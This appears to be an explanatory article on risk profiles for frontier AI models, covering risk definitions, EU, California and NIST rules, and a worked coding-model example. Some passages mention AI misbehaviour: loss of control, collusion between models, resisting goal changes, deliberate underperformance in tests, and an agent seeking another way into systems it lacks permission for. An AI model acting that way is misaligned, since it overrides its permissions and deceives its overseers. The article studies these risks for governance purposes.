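# Risk Profiles for Advanced AI Models

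## What is a risk profile of an AI model?

A risk profile of an AI model is a structured account of the harm the model could cause. It covers who could bring about the harm and under what conditions, how likely and severe it would be, which safeguards are in place against it, and how sure the assessors are of their answers.

The people who need a risk profile have different decisions to make. A hospital's purchasing office decides whether to buy a coding assistant, a regulator decides whether the assistant's developer must add protections before release, a military commander decides whether staff may rely on it in planning, and the developer decides whether to release it at all. Few of them could work from the same technical test report. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023) argues that risk is the right level of description for such a mixed audience. Managers already weigh the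 chance of bad events against benefits, the drafters of the EU's AI Act tied developers' duties to risk, and engineers can treat risk as the expected value of bad outcomes. Sherman and Eisenberg, who worked at the company Credo AI, also proposed a standard template for the profile.

### The basic terms

An AI model that writes computer code might also be able to find flaws in software. A maintainer can use it to find and repair flaws in their own program, but a criminal can use it to find the same kinds of flaws in somebody else's program and break in.

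A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, here the model's ability to find exploitable flaws. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. A risk, however, also involves how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. *Likelihood* is the chance of a particular harm within a stated period, such as the chance that a criminal group uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers within a year. The criminal group is the *threat actor*, a term that also covers individuals, states and, on some accounts, AI systems. *Severity* is the size of the harm, measured in deaths, money or days without service. *Exposure* is the extent to which people and things are within the hazard's reach. For the coding model, exposure depends on how many hospitals run the flawed software and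 how many strangers have access to the model, so it affects both likelihood and severity.

A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or check customers' identities and monitor what they do. The hospital can keep backups. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a frontier system is safe, follows the usual order of safety engineering, which is to eliminate the hazard if possible and otherwise reduce the risk. The developer of the coding model can hardly eliminate the hazard, because the same skill helps both the criminal and the maintainer. Some *residual risk* therefore remains after all the safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether to tolerate it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants providers to document this risk. Its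 *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains that doing so makes a provider think through the risks of deployment and informs the people who will bear them.

Definitions of risk also differ over whose losses count. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard for product safety, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The paper sets aside the better-known ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives, because that standard mainly concerns an organisation's own affairs. A developer may lose very little from an attack that ruins a hospital, so a profile of the developer's own risks could look reassuring even if the model endangered many other people.

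### Likelihood times severity

The basic formula multiplies likelihood by severity for each scenario and adds up the results:

$$R=\sum_i p_i \times s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the expected number of times scenario $i$ occurs in a year, and $s_i$ is the harm each time. For a rare event, $p_i$ is nearly equal to its yearly probability. The following invented figures describe the coding model before and after its developer adds an identity check that stops nine in ten ordinary criminals but no state-backed group.

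| Scenario | Loss each time | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals break into small firms | $2 million | 50 a year: $100 million | 5 a year: $10 million |
| A state-backed group disables a national payment system | $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 a year: $100 million | 1 in 1,000 a year: $100 million |
| Expected yearly loss | | $200 million | $110 million |

The total falls by 45%, but the chance of the catastrophe does not change. Someone who saw only the bottom row would think the check had removed nearly half the danger.

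The two scenarios also differ in how easily an assessor can check the risk estimates. Fifty break-ins a year soon show up in insurance claims, so an assessor can correct a wrong estimate. The attack on the payment system would most likely not happen for centuries. If its true probability were 1 in 100, its expected loss would be $1 billion a year instead of $100 million, but several years without an attack would do almost nothing to reveal the error.

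For these reasons, risk analysts tend to keep the scenarios separate. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Paté-Cornell (2025) describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes. In the invented case, this would mean stating the chance of losing more than, say, $10 billion in a year, which is 1 in 1,000 in both columns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a catastrophic outcome can justify including an unlikely scenario if there is a credible path to it. It cites the threshold for "catastrophic" in Britain's National Risk Register, which is more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

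Most real profiles of AI models contain few such numbers. Assessors often write "low" or "severe", or place each scenario on a grid of likelihood against impact, as the British register does. National security analysts split likelihood into threat and vulnerability. The formula is still a useful check on the words, because a "low" risk might be an improbable disaster or a common but minor harm, and the reader needs to know which it is.

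### Model, system and deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a *model* as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A *system* combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface, and *deployment* means putting the system into operational use.

The coding model shows why the three should be considered separately. By itself, it only turns text into text. Connected to the internet and a tool that runs programs, it becomes part of a system that could try out the flaws it finds on live machines. If a bank runs this system behind a firewall to check its own software, few outsiders can reach it. If the developer sells the same system to anyone with a credit card, exposure is far greater, although the model is identical. *Internal deployment*, a developer's own use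 of a model before or without public release, is also a form of deployment. Other people can build systems with an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can't withdraw such a model or enforce safeguards on it, so its risk profile has to account for systems the developer never saw.

These boundaries affect who notices which risks. NIST observes that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, while customers may not realise that a particular use carries risks the developer did not consider. Rule-makers also set them in different places. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) covers providers of models, not of AI systems, though one of its principles calls for assessment in context. By contrast, the World Internet Conference's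 *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts agents, groups of agents and robots built on a model as frontier AI in their own right, but excludes military uses. Two profiles may therefore appear to cover the same AI but describe different things, so a good profile names the model version, the tools attached to it and the setting.

### Frameworks, model cards and benchmark scores

A *risk framework* is the set of rules and steps an organisation uses to produce and judge risk profiles. It usually contains *thresholds*, which are levels of capability or risk at which stated safeguards or decisions are required. A developer can have one framework and a separate profile for every model. The EU's Code calls for a similar pair of documents, a Framework for the company and a Model Report that applies it to each model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens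 the Model Report to a model card.

A *model card* gives basic information about a model, such as its purpose, training data, test results and safety features, and may well mention risks. Sherman and Eisenberg objected to using model cards in place of risk profiles because the cards follow no standard list of risks and centre on intended uses, while the risks of a multi-purpose model often come from uses that its developer expects but does not intend. A card for the coding model might describe a tool for writing and reviewing programs, but a risk assessment must also consider its use for breaking into hospital computer systems.

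A *benchmark* score, the result of a standardised test, measures capability, but it is even easier to mistake for a measure of risk. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. This was a *capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do, which assessors often run with the safeguards switched off. To estimate how many break-ins to expect, one would also need to know who has access to the agent, which targets they would choose, whether defenders would repair the flaws first, and how much the agent adds to what the attackers could already do, known as its *uplift*. Touzet and colleagues argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. The score still matters, because the rest of the analysis would be much shorter for a model that found no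 flaws at all.

### The other meaning of "profile"

The US agency NIST uses the word "profile" in a different sense. In its *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a profile adapts NIST's general risk management framework to a particular setting or technology. A "use-case profile" might apply the framework to hiring or fair housing. A "current profile" describes how an organisation manages AI risk today, and a "target profile" describes how it would like to manage that risk. The organisation then lists what it must do to close the gap between the two. "Cross-sectoral" profiles cover technologies used in many industries, such as large language models.

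NIST's document on generative AI, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, is a cross-sectoral profile. So is Barrett, Newman and colleagues' *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). It recommends practices for developers, such as setting limits on tolerable risk and hiring testers to attack the model, but despite its title it describes no particular model. A profile in NIST's sense is mostly instructions to an organisation, whereas a risk profile in the ordinary sense describes the harms a given model could do.

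NIST itself uses the term in more than one way. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST published in October 2026, describes an "enterprise risk profile", which an organisation builds from its registers of individual risks. This is close to the ordinary sense, but it describes an organisation rather than a model. NIST is also revising the 2023 framework, so its vocabulary may change.

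### Frontier models and the four recurring risks

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Some definitions are wider. The World Internet Conference also includes the most capable models in specialised fields and sets no fixed threshold for size or for the computing power used in training. Under a definition based on capability, a model can stop being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though it has not changed and its hazards remain.

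Developers' frameworks for frontier models focus on a few dangers, and four areas recur across the frameworks. Under the Frontier Model Forum's criteria for selecting these dangers, the model must add to the risk that existing tools already pose, the harm must be large, there must be a credible path to it, and its effects must be fast or hard to reverse.

The *cyberattack* risk is that a model helps people find flaws and exploit them against critical infrastructure, or does much of that work itself. The *chemical and biological weapons* risk is that a model gives people with few resources the knowledge that only well-funded groups used to have. Frameworks usually group these weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN. *Loss of control* means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This could happen without a human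 attacker, and there is no historical record for estimating its probability. *Large-scale manipulation* means using AI to change what many people believe or do without their full awareness.

There is less agreement on including manipulation than on including the other three risks. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum saw consensus emerging only on CBRN, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour, its term for the area that includes loss of control. All its members' frameworks covered at least two of these. However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that providers must always assess under the EU's Code.

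The four areas omit many harms that a purchaser or regulator may care about, including biased decisions, leaked personal data and lost jobs. They also do not match the harms people already suffer most. The World Internet Conference ranks crime, damage to the reliability of information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing current concerns. It treats loss of control as a danger that could have far-reaching consequences and whose triggers are not yet well understood.

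## What should a risk profile contain?

### The Credo AI template

The template Sherman and Eisenberg proposed in 2023 covers many more kinds of harm than the four areas in developers' frameworks. It has nine categories: abuse and misuse, compliance, environmental and societal impact, explainability and transparency, fairness and bias, long-term and existential risk, performance and robustness, privacy, and security. An assessor works through all nine for every product to avoid overlooking a whole class of risk.

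A profile in this format has four parts. The introduction summarises the main risks and describes the product, its intended uses and its developer. The central part covers risks and safeguards, starting with a yes-or-no table that shows which of the nine risks apply to the product and whether the developer has done anything about each one. The third part gives test results, and the fourth lists the laws and standards the product meets, such as the EU's data protection regulation.

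Sherman and Eisenberg filled in the template for five products: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT programming interfaces, Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the image generator Midjourney. They used public documents and had no help from the developers. For each category, they thought of ways any use of the product, intended or not, could cause harm, and kept the scenarios that seemed plausible and relevant to corporate buyers and regulators. They emphasised scenarios that had recently attracted public attention. This helps buyers who have to answer questions about those scenarios, but it could steer assessors away from dangers that few people have discussed.

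The two had doubts about their own table. Its yes-or-no answers treat all risks as equally likely and equally bad, so the remote possibility that a language model starts acquiring resources for itself counts as much as the much more likely one that it brings racial stereotypes into hiring decisions. The table is just as crude about safeguards. For the imaginary coding model, "abuse and misuse" covers attacks by both ordinary criminals and state-backed groups, so a single "yes" for the identity check would hide the fact that it works only against the criminals.

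Scores based on probability and impact could distinguish the two attacks. But without records of actual harm, profilers would have to weigh the risks subjectively, and the scores would reflect their biases. Sherman and Eisenberg kept the yes-or-no table as the more conservative choice. They hoped a later method would let readers see the weights behind a score.

### Environment, threat source and capability

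A list of categories doesn't explain how a harm would come about. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, break each risk into three parts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's first report to apply the method, calls these the deployment environment (the conditions under which people would use the model), the threat source (who or what might cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model would have to be able to do).

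For cyberattacks, the environments range from anonymous criminal servers to secret state operations. The threat sources range from criminals who want to attack more targets at lower cost to state-sponsored groups. The capabilities include knowledge of computer security and general skills such as coding and reasoning. The assessors then combine the three into specific situations. For example, one set of hacking tests assumes a partly skilled attacker who uses the model to exploit known flaws more efficiently. Because of that assumption, the tests provide little evidence about what an expert team could do with the same model.

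A threat source can be something other than a person. According to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the website for the Shanghai project, the source is a malicious outsider in cases of misuse and the model's own tendency to undermine control in cases of loss of control. The framework attributes accidents to human error or the model's misjudgement, and "systemic" risks to a poor fit between the technology and existing institutions. The same three questions can therefore cover harms that nobody intended.

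The answers inform the decision about release. The laboratory sets "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, which permits routine deployment with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

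The laboratory's measurements cover less than its method does. In one experiment, it calculated a model's "safety score" as one minus the model's success rate in hacking challenges. That score would stay the same if a million more people were given the model. The laboratory also assigned no zone to collusion between AI agents, because it could not assess that risk from the model's capability alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in many companies' frameworks, which concentrate on capabilities and on tendencies such as deliberate underperformance in tests. They pay less systematic attention to the deployment context and to *affordances*, meaning what a model's tools and surroundings allow it to do.

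### The Berkeley guidance

Developers who follow the standards profile by Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, would produce much of the material for a risk profile. They should identify foreseeable misuses as well as uses, and update this work whenever they make a "go/no-go" decision, such as whether to begin a major stage of development. They should also record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. A regulator could then tell whether a company rejected a stronger safeguard because it was ineffective or because it was expensive.

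Barrett and colleagues include correlated failures among the causes of severe harm. If hundreds of hospitals use software built on one model, a single flaw could affect all of them at once. An assessor who looked at one hospital at a time would miss this. Their guidance also allows developers to omit sensitive details, such as security vulnerabilities, from public documents, especially if auditors or other suitable bodies can see them.

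### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities and could have large effects on public health, safety or society. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers can meet their duties by following a voluntary code or by other suitable means.

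The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits each signatory to sending a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, by the time it places the model on the market. The company can send the report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes that the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The AI Office sees the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

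In much of the Model Report, the company argues for going ahead with the model. It explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It describes the model's versions, capabilities, tendencies and expected uses, including any use in developing or testing other models. It also estimates each systemic risk, comparing the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

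The company must also supply its evidence. For every relevant test, it gives the method, the results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can use these samples to check the company's interpretation of the scores. The company attaches any available reports from independent evaluators who took part in the tests, or explains why it used none.

### California's disclosures

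California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires less detail but makes the disclosures compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

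AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) creates separate reporting channels for the public and the state. Before or when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on its website, which can be part of a model card. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

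Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the public has no right to see them. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

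The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped create or release a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". On a plain reading, an attack on a national payment system would not count if human hackers directed the model throughout. A report could therefore satisfy the law and still omit the worst scenario for the coding model. A California Assembly committee's analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

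### The fields of a risk profile

Together, these schemes suggest eleven fields for a risk profile. The EU's Model Report comes closest to covering them all.

An assessor should first identify the *model version and access*, including any attached tools. Companies may offer several versions under one name, some with more tools or fewer safeguards. Under the European Commission's Code, these versions generally count as one model for risk assessment, including those with few or no safeguards. A company therefore can't base its assessment only on the safest version.

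The *capabilities* field should describe what the model can do with its safeguards off, after testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities, so that readers can see what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. *Tendencies in behaviour* need a separate field because equally skilled models can behave differently. For example, one coding agent might stop when it lacks permission to enter a system, while another looks for a different way in. The tendencies listed in the Code include producing misinformation, colluding with other models and harmfully resisting changes to the model's goals.

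The field for *threat actors* should give their skills and resources, since a safeguard that stops an amateur may not stop a professional. The description can be as specific as the one in the Code's rules on protecting models from theft, where "non-state external threats" are operations roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The field for *pathways to harm* sets out the steps from the model's output to the injury or loss. In an attack on a hospital, for example, the attackers might discover a flaw and break in, and the hospital might then lose patient records and have to cancel surgeries. Writing down the steps shows which ones the model makes easier and where somebody could interrupt them. Good backups might prevent the cancellations even if the break-in succeeded.

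The profile should include evidence that *safeguards* work, because a reader learns little from a list of protections that nobody has tried to defeat. Signatories to the Code must make their safeguards robust to deliberate attack and describe their limits. Sherman and Eisenberg likewise warned readers of their profiles not to confuse reducing a risk with eliminating it.

The assessor should estimate *likelihood and severity* separately for each pathway, because a single total can hide a catastrophic risk. The Code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as ranges of probability and damage in euros. Assessors who use words should define them. *Uncertainty* should have its own field, because the same estimate might come from years of records or from one afternoon's discussion. The assessor can also use this field to state assumptions about how people will use the model, which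 the Model Report must also include.

*Untested areas* are easy to leave out of a risk profile. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which risks to track, one of which is that the company can find or build tests for the relevant capabilities. A severe risk could fail this criterion because nobody has devised a good test. The same assessment criticises OpenAI's framework for having no procedure to look for new kinds of risk before deployment. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, tell developers to track important risks even if they can't yet measure them. If a profile has no field for these risks, a reader may assume that a missing area is safe.

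The *assessor's independence* affects every other field. Sherman and Eisenberg thought the relationship between profiler and developer was perhaps the most influential factor in a profile. An outsider is less likely to omit facts that would embarrass the company, but the company's staff know more about the product and its tests. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and whose conclusions the company does not control. The profile should also record what access the assessor had, because an independent assessor who saw only public documents could easily miss a serious problem.

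Finally, a profile needs an *expiry date and triggers for revision*. Companies that follow the Code must update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant about the model has changed. They must update a report sooner if something seriously undermines the case for accepting the risks, such as new tools, new uses, a serious incident or near miss, or the discovery that a test was misleading. If the company itself plans the change, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

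The Shanghai laboratory's own updates show why individual fields need dates as well. The new version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of 13 models. The report was revised partly because models had become better at reasoning and coding, autonomous agents had spread and open-weight models were more widely used. Five of the seven risk areas were updated, but biological and chemical risks and collusion were not. A reader who saw only the cover date, February 2026, might think that all seven assessments were equally recent. By August, the newsletter AI Safety in China was reporting that the risk indices on Concordia AI's monitoring platform had risen severalfold.

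### One coding model in three settings

Suppose the developer of the imaginary coding model is considering three ways to use it. It could offer the model as a service, verifying customers' identities and monitoring for signs of misuse. It could release the weights for anyone to download. Or it could keep the model for its own engineers and let it work for hours at a time with access to the company's network.

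| Field | Monitored service | Open weights | Internal use with network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and access | Current version; identified customers | Original and all modified copies; anyone | Unreleased version; company staff |
| Capabilities | Finds flaws, using tools the developer allows | Same at release; users can add training and tools | Finds flaws and can also act on the company's network |
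| Tendencies | Developer can correct them in an update | Users can change them | Central to the assessment, because the model acts with little supervision |
| Threat actors | Dishonest customers, account thieves | Anyone with suitable computers | Insiders, intruders and, on some accounts, the model |
| Main pathway to harm | A customer disguises an attack as ordinary security work | An attacker works where nobody can watch | The model or an intruder reaches systems that the task did not involve |
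| Safeguards | Refusals, monitoring, account closure, withdrawal | Refusals that users can remove; defences at the target | Limited permissions, isolation, monitoring, shutdown |
| Likelihood and severity | Depends on how well monitoring works | More possible attackers; harm harder to stop | Fewer users, but they include people with access to valuable systems |
| Uncertainty | How many attackers escape notice | What others will build | How the model behaves over long tasks |
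| Untested areas | New ways to disguise requests | Most modified copies | Situations that arise only in real work |
| Independence | Outsiders can test the service | Outsiders can test the weights themselves | Outsiders need an invitation |
| Revision | New tools, customers or incidents | New modified versions or methods of attack | New permissions or near misses |

The model's basic skill at finding flaws is the same in every column, so a developer that has tested whether it can find a certain kind of flaw doesn't need to repeat the test for each setting. Most of the other fields change because they depend on access, tools or supervision. The developer's options after an incident also differ. It can close an abusive customer's account or cut off its own agent's network access, but it can't recall a downloaded copy. Under the EU's Code, a company no longer has to protect a model against theft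 once it has published the weights, since anyone can already get them.

The legal duties change too. If the developer were large enough for SB 53 to apply in full, either form of release would require a public transparency report. Internal use would not, because the law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. The developer would only have to send the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments. The table suggests that outsiders find internal use the hardest setting to examine on their own.

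Two events in 2026 resemble parts of this example. On 7 April, Anthropic published a detailed, 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, although the public could not use the model. Anthropic was offering it only to selected partners because of its skill at cyberattacks. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that this restriction was meant to give defenders a head start.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks. Staff observed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. In the table's terms, internal use revealed an untested area and triggered a revision.

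### Does safety belong to the model?

The table implies that nobody can judge whether the coding model is safe without knowing its setting. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is true of AI models in general in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like an ordinary message about a work deadline, and the model that writes it never sees the harmful web page or file. The model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

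Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless for bioengineering. They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners for phishing, should be outside the model. They also want assessors to measure *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to that from existing models and other tools.

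The essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument is weaker for problems such as bias and accidents. Even for misuse, they accept a few exceptions. For example, they think it is important to train models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also see an advantage in keeping models on the developer's servers, because the developer can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal much more about a user's purpose than a single request does.

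Cullen O'Keefe agreed with several of these points in his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), but objected to the general rule. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model, while others belong in the system around it or in the setting where people use it. Deciding which is best takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that exclude either approach don't help.

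Both sides accept some safeguards in the model and some outside it, so they disagree less in practice than the titles suggest. They differ mainly over where an assessor should expect to find the important safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that a profile that simply calls a model "safe" makes little sense, and that each deployment needs its own profile, including outside defences such as how quickly hospitals repair known flaws. O'Keefe's view suggests a common core on the model's capabilities, tendencies and built-in safeguards, with a supplement for each setting. This would save work and help people who download an open-weight model and have to assess their own uses. The EU's Code is closer to O'Keefe's position, since it focuses on models but calls for assessment in context.

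The argument about missing context is strongest when someone asks for a single email or piece of code. It is weaker for an agent that spends hours on a company's network, because the agent has access to its instructions, its permissions and the results of its own actions. Whether it stays within those permissions depends partly on how the developer trained it. For the internal version of the coding model, an assessor would therefore need to closely study the model's behaviour as well as the network's defences.

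The same disagreement returned with Mythos. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that focusing on keeping the model from malicious users concentrates power in a few companies and distracts from strengthening computer systems against attack. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later defence of Narayanan and Kapoor's position, adds that restricting access depends on a single barrier, while society can spread its defences more widely. But Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object to treating the model only as a misuse problem and want policymakers to consider it a possible source of loss of control. If they are right, a profile that examined only customers and outside defences would leave out an important part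 of the risk.

### Breadth and depth

People often call for "holistic" risk assessments, which can mean either covering many areas of risk, as Sherman and Eisenberg's nine categories do, or following one risk all the way from the model to the eventual harm. AI as Normal Technology uses the word for assessments that look beyond the model, and gives an example of one that stopped too soon. OpenAI studied whether a language model helped people find information about biological threats more easily than the internet alone. Comparing the model with the internet was an improvement on earlier studies, but an attacker would also need a laboratory, materials and equipment, and the study did not examine whether AI would help with those.

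A profile can be broad but lack depth. An assessor could mark "yes" in all nine of Sherman and Eisenberg's categories without explaining how any of the harms would happen. Conversely, a thorough study of cyberattacks would be of limited use to a hospital that wanted to know whether the model might leak patients' data.

Each added area takes up some of the assessors' limited time and makes the document longer, and few readers will finish a very long one. Assessors who write a page on a minor risk may have less time to check whether the main safeguard works. The Frontier Model Forum's selection criteria help keep developers' lists short, but a list fixed in advance can leave out a danger that nobody foresaw.

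The EU's Code offers a reasonable compromise. Companies must always assess the four risks, but they must also consider a much wider range, from privacy and discrimination to the environment and the concentration of power, and work out which of these are systemic risks for the model in question. The depth of each assessment should be proportional to the risk. For the coding model, an assessor might trace the attacks on hospitals and payment systems, and unauthorised actions by the internal agent, step by step. The entries on privacy and bias could be shorter at first, with more work if the model will handle patients' records. If nobody had tested the model's ability to manipulate people, the profile should state that.

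## Why did early risk frameworks miss the most advanced models?

### The EU's AI Act

The first version of the EU's AI Act would probably not have required the developer of the imaginary coding model to assess its risks. *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the European Commission's proposal, would have prohibited a few practices, placed requirements on "high-risk" systems and required providers of some others, such as chatbots, to tell people they were dealing with AI. Whether a system was high-risk depended mainly on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider intended and described in the instructions and sales material. The listed purposes included choosing job applicants, grading students and helping to run water or electricity supplies, but not writing software.

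The proposal would have let the Commission update the list of techniques that counted as AI and add high-risk purposes in the areas already listed. Neither power would have let it add a model with no particular purpose to the high-risk list, although the European Parliament's official summary calls the proposal's definition of AI "future-proof".

Governments noticed the problem within months. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text that the Slovenian presidency circulated on 29 November, had a separate article on general-purpose systems. The article largely exempted them, because selling such a system would not in itself bring it under the AI Act. A company that gave the system a regulated purpose, such as sorting job applications, would take on a provider's legal duties.

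The Council changed its position during 2022, and the text it adopted that December would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models", and negotiators reached a deal that December. Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a law firm's edition of the text as of 21 January 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. The adopted Act kept these rules and came into force in August 2024. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

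Lawmakers also needed a way to tell which models posed systemic risk. Under the Act, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. Engineers often estimate this number for a language model with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With twice as many parameters, it would need 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply. A provider can still argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its test results or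 its number of users.

### NIST's framework and the generative AI profile

NIST's 2023 framework did not have the same fault, because NIST wrote it for any sector and any use and did not exclude general-purpose models. It also covered extreme risks and the period before release. Barrett and colleagues quote its advice that, where catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage them.

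NIST's framework lacked detail. Its four functions, govern, map, measure and manage, would suit a credit-scoring program as well as a chatbot, so a company with a large language model had to work out which risks to look for. NIST published the framework in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an executive order that October required the agency to produce a companion for generative AI. The resulting profile, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons and confident false statements, and suggests actions for each. NIST was able to add this profile within 18 months without rewriting the framework, while the EU had to change the structure of its law.

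### A model without an intended use

The histories of these two documents suggest several causes. The first is the EU's decision to sort systems by intended use. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, gave an example in a letter to NIST, *NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the Executive Order* (2024). A system built to scan résumés, it argued, has a high risk of discriminating against job applicants and a low risk of encouraging self-harm, but both risks are unknown for a foundation model considered in the abstract.

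The Council's 2021 text delayed risk assessment until somebody chose a use for the model. An employer that openly adopts a model for hiring can carry out that assessment, but a criminal who uses a coding model to break into a hospital's computers will not register as its provider. The developer is often the only company that could assess the risk of deliberate misuse in advance, but the text did not cover developers.

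### A finished product

Product safety law usually has the manufacturer check a product before selling it. The 2021 proposal followed this pattern for high-risk AI. Because software changes, it also required monitoring after sale and a new assessment after any "substantial modification". It let providers of systems that keep learning describe the expected changes in advance. These rules assume that the provider can foresee, or at least observe, what the product becomes.

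Developers of general-purpose models often can't predict the risks their models will pose. CDT's letter points out that other companies may adapt a foundation model in ways its assessors cannot see, with unknown effects on its risks. A model's behaviour can also surprise its developer when the task changes. OpenAI attributed part of the problem with the long-horizon model described earlier to persistence, because a model that works for longer has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A user can increase this risk without altering the model by giving it a longer task.

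### Divided responsibility

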